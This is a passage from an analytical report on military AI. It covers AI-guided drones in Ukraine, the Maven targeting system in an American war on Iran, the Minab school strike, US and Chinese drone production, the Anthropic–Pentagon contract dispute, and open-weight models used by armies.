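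If guidance did raise the hit rate from 20 to 80 percent, a side would need 1.25 drones per hit instead of five. With a $500 drone and a $50 module, the cost per hit would fall from $2,500 to about $690. A cheap chip and a narrow model would then provide a large military advantage.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of drones that have such guidance. It may still be small for short-range drones. Ukraine makes millions of them a year, and NORDA Dynamics, one of several suppliers, had delivered a little over 50,000 guidance modules by early 2026. The share is probably much higher among the "middle strike" drones that attack supply lines far behind the front. Axe says Ukraine makes tens of thousands of these a year. The Hornet, which has a range of more than 200 kilometers, can detect, track and attack targets by itself. Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months,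 according to a defense source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). Axe reports that middle-strike drones with AI began hitting Russian convoys relentlessly in the spring of 2026.

AI has played a smaller part in Ukraine's defense against Russian drones. Ukraine's air force told Romanenko (2026), in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*, that interceptor drones, which ram or blow up other drones in the air, accounted for 30 percent of the Russian drones Ukraine destroyed by the end of winter. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts their success rate above 60 percent. But AI helped in only dozens of strikes on Shahed-type drones, which are Iranian-designed long-range attack drones, between November 2025 and June 2026, according to a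 New York Times report reposted by the blogger JL (2026). Most of the gain evidently came from cheap drones and human pilots.

Narrow models also need good training data, and Ukraine has a lot of it. The office of the President of Ukraine says that drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025 and that the armed forces recorded every strike. Neither the United States nor China has fought a war that could produce comparable data. Ukraine is willing to share its data with Britain, according to Forces News' *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race*. Access to such data may be more useful for recognizing a camouflaged truck than having the best chatbot.

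### How quickly each side copied the other

In the spring of 2024, Russia began using drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which makes them immune to radio jamming. Ukraine was using similar drones in large numbers about a year later. Army Technology reports that as many as 80 percent of fiber-optic drones miss. Ukraine moved faster with its interceptors, adding AI guidance about three months after it began deploying human-piloted versions.

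Russia has used American chips to put machine vision into its drones. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer sold for robots and cameras, in Russia's Lancet attack drone. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said it had found a newer Jetson, mounted in a Chinese minicomputer, in a drone called the V2U. The agency said the V2U could search for and select targets without a pilot. If that is accurate, the V2U fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon better than most Ukrainian drones do. American export controls forbid selling these chips to Russia, which also has no company near the AI frontier.

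The United States has also copied a weapon from a less advanced country. In December 2025, it announced that it had sent a squadron of LUCAS attack drones, modeled on Iran's Shahed, to the Middle East. Russia had been launching Shaheds at Ukraine since 2022.

These cases suggest that a lead in drone guidance lasts months, or perhaps a year, no matter who has the best general models. The advantage may end even sooner, since Army Technology reports that new countermeasures can make the best drone designs obsolete within weeks.

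### Maven and the war on Iran

The most important military use of frontier models so far has been in the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets, and helps planners match them with aircraft and munitions. The United States used it in the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026.

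Accounts differ on how much of this work Anthropic's Claude did within Maven. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says that Claude scanned and summarized documents, and that language models could not yet suggest strategies or make targeting decisions. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude helped suggest about 1,000 targets on the first day.

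Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claims that planning 1,000 strikes for one day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Assuming 40-hour weeks, the work per strike would have fallen from four hours to about 14 seconds. Palantir sells the system, and the figures presumably leave out the time lawyers and commanders spend reviewing targets.

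American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. That is an average of about 325 a day after the first day. If one person could plan 1,000 strikes in an afternoon, something other than planning must have limited the pace, such as the supply of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets. By July the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was "mostly exhausted".

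Speed probably helped more in protecting aircrews. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A warning about a missile launcher may be worthless to a pilot if it takes half an hour to arrive.

The faster strikes did not bring a conclusive victory. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Central Command said it had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days, but that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

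The Pentagon later stopped using Claude in a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use. Sankar says it switched to models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, with no operational impact. According to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026), the government had already said in a lawsuit that it used xAI's model Grok to enable strikes on Iran. If Sankar is right, no single frontier model was essential. But most of the replacements also came from leading American companies, so the switch doesn't show that a model seven months behind would have done as well. Data on how often planners chose Nemotron, which is not a frontier model, would help show whether it would have.

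### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156, including 120 children, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. The building had once been part of the naval base next door, but satellite images cited by Air Force Times show a wall between them by 2016. The school also had its own website.

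Officers at Central Command had set the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times (2026). Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* explains that officers are supposed to check old data like this against imagery from another agency. Nobody seems to have done this properly.

Albergotti's sources blame people for the mistake. The base was a fixed target, probably from a list analysts had built over decades, whereas the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Software that compared old and new satellite images, or simply searched the internet, might have found the school.

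Later reports describe a larger role for the software. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), Pentagon investigators blamed old intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, according to 凤凰网, citing American reports. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence.

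Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated alerts from the military's own software to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Later CNN reporting carried by KEYT says senior commanders ignored the alerts because they were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so outsiders can't yet determine how much each failure contributed.

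These accounts are compatible. People can put a mistake on a target list, and software can then help them strike the whole list before anyone finds the mistake. If one entry in 500 is wrong, a force that strikes 1,000 targets will hit about two wrong places unless someone corrects the list first, and a slower campaign leaves more time to do that. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors.

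Image recognition can add errors of its own. In Pentagon data from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad conditions. Human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. Newer models are probably better than Maven was then. But even a perfect model could not have used the analyst's note about Minab without access to the system that contained the note.

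### How frontier models could matter more

A frontier model can improve a drone without running on it. Engineers can use one to write flight software, sort training images or work out why a drone keeps losing its target. This could matter a great deal in a war where each side keeps defeating the other's latest design.

Suppose each version of a drone's software works for *E* weeks before the enemy finds a countermeasure, and engineers then need *F* weeks to field a new version. The drones work for a share of the time equal to

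E / (E + F)

If the enemy takes six weeks to find a countermeasure and the repair takes another six, the drones work half the time. If AI cuts the repair to one week, they work 86 percent of the time. But if the enemy's AI also cuts the time to find a countermeasure to one week, they work only half the time again. A seven-month lead would last for about four rounds of the seven-week cycle, which could be enough to win a campaign. This is probably the best argument for Anthropic's claim that new abilities could reach the battlefield in weeks. It assumes that an army can test the software and install it on thousands of drones within the one-week repair period.

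Engineers can also train drones in simulation. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich trained a racing drone called Swift for less than an hour on a single workstation, and it won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its training evidently didn't require a frontier model or much compute. But people designed that training, and frontier models can take over some of that work. The same year, Nvidia researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 write the scoring rules that simulated robots learn from. Its rules worked better than human experts' rules on 83 percent of 29 tasks.

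With a much better model, a small team might test thousands of swarm tactics overnight, but the tactics would be only as good as the simulation. If the simulation misrepresents how the enemy jams radios or hides vehicles, the swarm will learn tactics for conditions it won't face in combat. Combat data would again be valuable, and a country could not get it just by building a better general model.

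Better AI could help design airframes, sensors and batteries, but as with drugs, the later stages of development would limit the gain, because engineers would still have to build and fly prototypes.

A better model leads more directly to a military advantage in cyber operations, because the attack itself is software. In July 2025, Ukrainian hackers working with military intelligence claimed to have destroyed 47 terabytes of data at Gaskar, a Russian drone manufacturer. People planned that attack, but a country with a model like Mythos Preview months before its rival might disrupt many factories or command networks at once. It would also have to protect its own factories and networks, since a drone fleet that depends on frequent software updates is an attractive target for hackers.

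If China had the better frontier models, it could gain the same advantages in software and cyber operations. It might also put new software into more drones, given its manufacturing strength. But China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it would depend on simulations, exercises and any data Russia shared. The United States has more recent combat experience, though little of it involves large numbers of small drones, and it could ask Ukraine for its data.

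### Whether drones have changed war

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) rejected three common claims about drones. They argued that drones would not give attackers a general advantage, because air defenses and electronic warfare could stop them. Drones would not make weak countries equal to strong ones, because using them well took expensive supporting equipment and skilled people. Nor would they end close combat, because ground troops could still hide. In their view, air warfare was still a competition between forces trying to hide and forces trying to find them.

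They tested these ideas against the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, but only for large drones weighing more than 600 kilograms. Early fighting in Ukraine supported the ideas for drones of that size. Ukraine's Turkish-made Bayraktar drones destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, then largely disappeared from the front as Russia organized its air defenses. Most of the drones that now matter in Ukraine are much smaller and cheaper, and some can keep attacking despite jamming.

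Drones still often fail to get past a prepared defense. In December 2025, about 17 percent of Russia's Shahed-type drones hit their targets, or 28 percent excluding decoys, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. The rate was as low as 5 percent in some of the largest and deepest attacks. Sending more drones at once did not reliably overwhelm the defenders, and guidance that resists jamming doesn't protect a drone from an interceptor.

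Recent evidence fits the claim about weak countries less well. Ukraine has a much smaller economy than Russia and has used cheap drones to make up for shortages of soldiers and shells. CNAS observed in 2025 that less advanced countries could easily adapt new AI tools for the battlefield. Ukraine has also received substantial foreign money and intelligence, so its experience only partly shows what a weaker country can do with drones alone.

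The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the military analyst Amos Fox, who argues that drones can't take or hold territory. President Zelensky also says that infantry still carries out the fundamental tasks. But Forces News reports that drones kill or severely wound 35,000 Russians a month. That figure is hard to verify in wartime, but even if the true number is much lower, drones have made it very dangerous for troops and supply trucks to move near the front. With enough drones, a defender may be able to stop an enemy from capturing a town, even if drones can't capture one themselves.

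## Who can build and field autonomous weapons in quantity

Armies in Ukraine lose attack drones by the million, so good guidance software is of little use to a country that can't keep building drones. China's drone industry is much larger than that of the United States. The United States has more experience using AI in war, but it has only recently begun to order attack drones in large numbers, and most of its armed forces have lost access to some of the best American AI models because of a dispute with Anthropic.

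### Factories, orders and deliveries

In November 2025 Daniel Driscoll, then secretary of the US Army, told Reuters that Russia and Ukraine were each producing about four million drones a year and that China could probably make more than twice as many. The US Army was buying about 50,000 a year, and Driscoll was promoting a much larger Army drone program. Most of China's drones are civilian, so the Chinese figure is a guess at what its factories could make in a war.

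The main American program for small attack drones, Drone Dominance, tests them in contests called Gauntlets and buys from the best performers. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the first contest led to orders for about 30,000 drones and that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 after the second. The drones seem to be improving quickly. In the first contest, only 24 percent flew 10 kilometers, while a few months later all 11 models tested at long range reached 15 kilometers.

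Deliveries are much smaller. The Pentagon announced in November that it had sent more than 25,000 unmanned and counter-drone systems to Central Command in 2026, for about $782 million. But more than 24,000 of these were defenses against drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026).

| Country or program | Drones | What the number means |
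|---|---|---|
| China | More than 8 million a year | Possible production, estimated by Driscoll |
| Russia and Ukraine | About 4 million a year each | Production, estimated by Driscoll |
| Drone Dominance, whole program | More than 200,000 by 2027 | Goal |
| Drone Dominance, second contest | About 60,000 | Planned purchases |
| Drone Dominance, first contest | About 30,000 | Orders |
| US Central Command | More than 1,300 in 2026 | Attack drones delivered |

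Ukraine's four million drones a year average about 11,000 a day. At that rate, the 90,000 drones from the two American contests would last about eight days, and the 1,300 delivered to Central Command would last less than three hours.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the United States would fight China very differently. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, so a drone with a range of 15 kilometers would be useful only to troops already on Taiwan or on a ship close to the fighting. Longer-range weapons such as LUCAS, the American copy of Iran's Shahed, would matter more. LUCAS is in service, and Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) includes a photo of one that took off from a Navy ship.

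Factory capacity may soon limit US drone production more than money does. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $53.6 billion for drones and related systems, with $16.9 billion of that for buying unmanned systems, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). The Army earlier planned to buy 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or about $2,900 each. At that price, $16.9 billion would buy nearly six million drones. The same amount would buy fewer than half a million LUCAS drones, which reportedly cost about $35,000 each.

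Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also wants about $50 billion in one-time funding for autonomous and robotic systems. He promised "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and millions later. Known orders are still far below those numbers.

### Chinese parts

Drone motors need strong magnets made with rare-earth metals. The International Energy Agency estimates that China made 94 percent of the world's sintered rare-earth magnets, the strongest kind, in 2024. China also makes more than three-quarters of the world's batteries, which the New York Times (2025) reported that the Pentagon and the big AI companies badly need.

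China has already used this dependence against an American company. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio lost its battery supplier, rationed customers to one battery per drone and did not expect new suppliers until the following spring. American law already barred the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios or cameras, but the ban did not cover motors or batteries.

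The Pentagon said the drones in the second Gauntlet had "a supply chain more closely tied to the American industrial base", but it gave no figure for their remaining Chinese content.

Military drones need so few magnets that the United States could probably end this particular dependence. At a generous 50 grams per small drone, a million drones would need 50 tonnes. MP Materials, an American company in which the Pentagon has invested, plans to be able to make 10,000 tonnes a year after it opens a new factory in 2028. A modest stockpile would cover the gap until then.

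Motors and batteries take longer to replace because new suppliers have to match Chinese prices and quality. Airframes are the easiest part, since a small workshop can cut a frame from a sheet of carbon fiber. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered a batch of 1,000 drones assembled from parts made in Ukraine, although some raw materials still came from abroad. If a country at war can do this, the United States presumably can too. But China's advantage is greatest in the first months of a war, before new factories open, which is also when a six-month AI lead would matter most.

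### From Replicator to a drone command

The United States has missed a target of this kind before. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The March 2024 spending bill gave the initiative $200 million, far less than Hicks had predicted (Albon, 2024, *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill*). In January 2025, *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) described doubts about whether it would survive. According to press reports, the Pentagon had received only hundreds of systems by the August 2025 deadline.

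The Pentagon has since reorganized repeatedly. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems in July 2026. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to both buy and use drones. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Ukraine had shown the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", and that no single type of drone wins wars. This is close to Horowitz's argument that a new weapon favors the armies most able to reorganize around it.

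The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A November 30 memo schedules it to begin operating on October 1, 2027, and the Pentagon hopes to nominate its commander by January 7 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate some existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

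Drones also compete with older weapons for money. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* that the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone budget if Congress refused $350 billion in extra defense funds. Considering such cuts is a better sign of commitment than a speech, but the services and members of Congress who favor those weapons could still block the cuts.

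### What China has fielded and what it has displayed

Chinese military writers divide modern warfare into three stages. Mechanization gave armies tanks and aircraft, "informatization" connected them through networks, and "intelligentization" will use AI to help them observe, decide and attack faster than an enemy. China's 2019 defense white paper described intelligent warfare as approaching, and in 2022 Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. The Pentagon says Chinese planners want to use AI to find weak points in the network of sensors, bases and communications that American forces depend on, and strike those points precisely.

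Some Chinese drones are clearly in service. In April 2023 Taiwan's defense ministry tracked a TB-001, a drone that can carry missiles, as it flew all the way around the island. The Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, reported in early 2026 that China had converted old J-6 fighters into attack drones and stationed some 200 of them at airfields near the Taiwan Strait. Analysts can count aircraft like these in satellite images, but the images don't show how much the aircraft do without a pilot. A converted J-6 may just fly a programmed route.

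A Chinese state company flew a swarm of 119 drones in 2017, and another test in 2020 launched a swarm from tubes on a truck. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a system that it said let one soldier control more than 200 drones. None of these demonstrations showed how a swarm performs when an enemy jams its radios and shoots at it.

Parades are even weaker evidence, because a vehicle on a truck may be a working weapon, a prototype or a model, and even a working one doesn't show how many others exist. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed stealthy attack drones, uncrewed fighters and large robot submarines. Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* cites New York Times reporting that China's display of autonomous drones had "set off alarm bells".

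Reports since late 2024 have claimed that the Chinese government ordered almost a million small attack drones for delivery by 2026. This number would matter most, but it is very uncertain. The reports trace back to a statement attributed to one state-owned arms company, and no public record shows any deliveries. If the order is real, it is more than ten times as large as the known orders and planned purchases from the first two American contests.

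### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The contract terms for their version allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

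Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth replied that companies should not have a veto over military decisions, just as Raytheon does not choose the targets of its missiles. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told Pirate Wires that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance. He defended autonomous weapons by citing Golden Dome, a planned missile shield whose satellites would have to hit missiles traveling at five times the speed of sound.

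On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

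The war on Iran began the next day, with Claude still in use. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start replacing Claude in operations in Iran. Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026) pointed out that the armed forces had gained valuable experience with Claude in the war and in the capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro, and that removing it could help China.

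The ban reached weapons contractors in July. In a memo dated July 9, the Air Force Research Laboratory told them to report any use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The removal deadline was four weeks before the Pentagon's own. Contractors often buy software from companies that buy it from others, so many could not easily tell whether they were using Claude. Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) adds that different offices, sometimes in the same agency, were asking contractors to certify different things.

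About a month later, the Air Force told contractors to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove anything for now. It warned that this could change again as the lawsuits proceeded. The New York Times saw a copy of the message, and The Philadelphia Inquirer carried its report under the title *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). A Pentagon official told the Times that the pause was temporary and that the department-wide ban was absolute. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it doesn't rely on any single language model.

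The ban had a large exception from early on. The National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, kept using Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test American networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones. A recently departed official said giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

Courts have disagreed about whether the ban is legal. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She also found that Anthropic could not access Claude once it was running on a national security system. But the government had labeled the company a risk under two laws, and on September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the label under the other law. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation, according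 to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

It is hard to know how much the armed forces lost. In September Michael said they had moved about 90 percent of their classified AI work to other suppliers and that users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", though he would be unlikely to say otherwise. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), another official said that a task taking four hours on government computers took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official blamed the government's system, which did not let staff build AI agents or connect a model to their email. A better model alone would therefore not have closed the gap. New models can arrive quickly when the Pentagon and a supplier agree. The Pentagon says it put a version of Google's Gemini into use four days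 after its commercial release.

An army therefore doesn't automatically get to use its country's best model, although the damage was probably limited because other American companies were close behind Anthropic. If Anthropic had been two years ahead, it would have had much more bargaining power, and the Pentagon would have had to accept its terms, force it to cooperate or fight with clearly worse AI. The drones don't run Claude, but banning contractors from using it could slow any engineers who write drone software with it.

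### The Chinese army's obstacles

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that China "can put its tech sector to work for its military tomorrow", while the United States has to pass a bill first. Chinese law does give the state strong powers. The 2017 National Intelligence Law, for example, requires companies to assist intelligence work. No Chinese AI company is known to have had a public dispute with the army like Anthropic's with the Pentagon. The army has also shown interest in commercial models. Reuters found military tenders from 2025 that specified DeepSeek's models.

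State direction can also produce worse AI. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training kept failing, and DeepSeek had to delay the model. Even when a company does what the state wants, the military may not get a good product. A tender shows that some military office wanted a product, not that soldiers use it.

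Corruption has badly damaged Chinese procurement. Li Shangfu, who ran the army's equipment department from 2017 to 2022, became defense minister but lost the job within months. The Communist Party expelled him in 2024 for bribery. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that the arms revenues of China's largest weapons companies fell by 10 percent that year, as investigations delayed or canceled contracts. Revenues at Norinco, which makes drones and armored vehicles, fell by 31 percent. The investigations might eventually make procurement more honest, but they slowed it while American spending on drones was starting to grow.

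They have also deprived the army of some of its little combat experience. In January 2026 the government announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the army's most senior general and one of the few still serving who had fought in the border war with Vietnam. Infantry combat in 1979 would not prepare anyone to manage drone swarms, however. The greater harm may be that officers who have seen a general fall become more reluctant to report that a weapon doesn't work.

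Chinese specialists worry about similar problems. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed 64 Chinese-language articles on military AI. The writers complained of poor military data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing, and several thought China was behind the United States. Some may have exaggerated these weaknesses to win research money, but the complaints about data and testing are plausible for an army that hasn't fought a war in decades.

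### Rules on human control

American policy does not require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces field them. The directive exempts some defensive systems that a person supervises, such as guns that protect a ship from missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. The rules can add months of paperwork and testing but don't prevent the United States from fielding such weapons. The revision that President Trump ordered in June could speed up the process.

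China has not published a comparable directive. In 2018 it told a United Nations meeting that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined these weapons so narrowly that a ban might cover almost nothing. Among other requirements, a weapon had to be impossible to stop after launch and able to learn to exceed what people expected of it. A drone that chose its own targets would therefore fall outside the ban if someone could still shut it off.

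Both countries' public policies allow them to field autonomous weapons. The Chinese army may have stricter internal rules, since its leaders value central control and may not want machines making decisions that they wouldn't leave to junior officers. Outsiders can't check whether such rules exist, but if they do, they could hold China back more than any treaty.

### Which country would gain more from the same model

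Suppose both countries got the same new model, and it helped their engineers write better guidance software. The number of extra hits would be

N × q × d

where *N* is the number of drones, *q* is the share that get the new software and *d* is the increase in their hit rate. If the United States had 200,000 drones, its goal for 2027, and the software raised the hit rate of all of them by 20 percentage points, it would gain 40,000 hits. With a million drones, China would gain 200,000. But if China managed to update only a fifth of them, the two countries would gain the same.

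By this reasoning, the model most helps the country with more drones, as long as that country can keep their software up to date. The United States would need much better software or faster updates to make up for a fleet one-fifth the size. Scharre (2026), a former Army Ranger who writes on military AI, similarly argues that drones and AI won't give the United States the kind of lead it once had in stealth and precision weapons.

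If both countries had the same model, the United States would probably gain more from using it at headquarters. It has used Maven in a real war, it has about seven times as much compute as China, and it has more satellites, aircraft and ships whose information a model can combine. It could also run more copies for cyber operations. These advantages would matter most in a short war fought largely with existing weapons. In a war that lasted a year or more, China's factories would probably matter more, particularly if China had cut off the supply of motors and batteries to the United States.

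If China had the better model, its army would still have to overcome its procurement and testing problems, but it would have less need to be efficient than an opponent with far fewer drones.

These judgments depend on Chinese figures that nobody outside the government can confirm. China doesn't publish how many attack drones it has, how many can find targets by themselves or how they perform under jamming. Public procurement notices leave out secret contracts, and many American estimates come from officials who are asking for larger budgets. If the million-drone order is real, the Chinese fleet in the example is about the right size. If it isn't, China may have no more attack drones ready for use than the United States plans to have by 2027, and its advantage would be how quickly its factories could make more.

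## How open-weight models and exports change the balance

AI models spread between countries much more easily than the chips that run them or the factories that build AI weapons. A rival can therefore get a model only months behind the best one and still lack the chips and factories to use it as widely as the leader does.

| Channel | What the rival gets | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | A working model it can modify and run in private | Compute, training data and the skill to build a better model |
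| Distillation | Examples that teach particular skills | The stronger model and the methods behind it |
| Chip sales and rented computing | The means to train and run its own models | The ability to make such chips |
| Finished weapons | Equipment it can use almost at once | Factories, spare parts and often the software |
| Published methods | Ideas that can save years of research | Unpublished details and the compute to apply them |
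| People | Experience and judgment | Their former colleagues and equipment |
| Theft | Possibly a complete model or design | The industry needed to use it |

### What an army can do with a downloaded model

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper about a military chatbot they had built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Chinese army, according to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). They adapted a version with 13 billion parameters, small even then, using about 100,000 records of military dialogue. The researchers needed little from Meta, though the paper doesn't show that any soldier used the chatbot. Llama's license prohibited military use, as SiliconANGLE's *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use* (2024) points out, but Meta had no practical way to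 enforce that in China. That November, Meta changed its policy to let American agencies use Llama for defense.

Chinese military offices now ask mostly for Chinese models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents that named DeepSeek over six months in 2025. These are a tiny share of the total, since the army's purchasing website posts about 25,000 notices a day, but secret contracts would not appear there.

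Chinese military units have sought DeepSeek for uses ranging from office work to weapons. McFaul and Bresnick describe two notices in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. One unit wanted the model for translation, summaries and comparing images, and another wanted it in a system for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles. A third notice asked for a cyber range, a network where soldiers practice attacks, that could work with DeepSeek. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), two House committees cited similar records in November 2026 but did not identify a live operation that used the model.

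*China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that the Chinese army has also explored running Kimi and other Chinese models on isolated networks. An important advantage of open weights is that a developer can't withdraw a model an army has already downloaded, or see what the army does with it, so a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon would matter much less.

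Experts at a Chinese artillery academy think DeepSeek's R1 is too large for small drones, and other Chinese military researchers complain that DeepSeek's models sometimes assign targets too aggressively. The Jamestown Foundation notes that the army's evaluators have also criticized tests that used too few samples.

Running the best open-weight models takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to OODA Loop. Even stored at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, so one copy needs at least 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. In May 2025 a Chinese military laboratory asked for 16 H100s, enough for the much smaller versions of DeepSeek and Qwen it planned to use but too few for Kimi K3. One copy can serve many people at once, but an army that wanted thousands of AI agents working all day would need a data center.

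Weights also come without the original training data or most of the developer's experience. Adapting a model to a new task can be cheap, as it was for the Llama researchers, but building a better successor takes the resources of a large AI company.

### Why Chinese companies give their models away

Releasing a model's weights can help its developer catch up. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026, other developers had made more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen. Open weights also help a company that is short of chips, because customers can run the model on their own. A foreign bank that would not send its data to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines.

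The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China argue that Beijing supports open models to make other countries dependent on them, and that the companies behind them have begun to charge for their products. State support and ordinary business motives could both be reasons for releasing open models.

Some Chinese companies already keep their strongest models closed. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max in 2025, and Baidu, which had published earlier models, kept the weights of ERNIE 5.0 private. A company has more to lose from publishing as it approaches the frontier, so if China took the lead, its developers would probably publish less. If they published their best models anyway, the United States, which has about seven times as much compute, could run more copies of them than China could.

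Countries with no frontier developer gain a lot from open weights. A health ministry can adapt a model to local languages, keep patients' records in the country and continue using the model after a dispute with the developer's government. The ministry still has to obtain chips to run it and depends on someone else for the next version.

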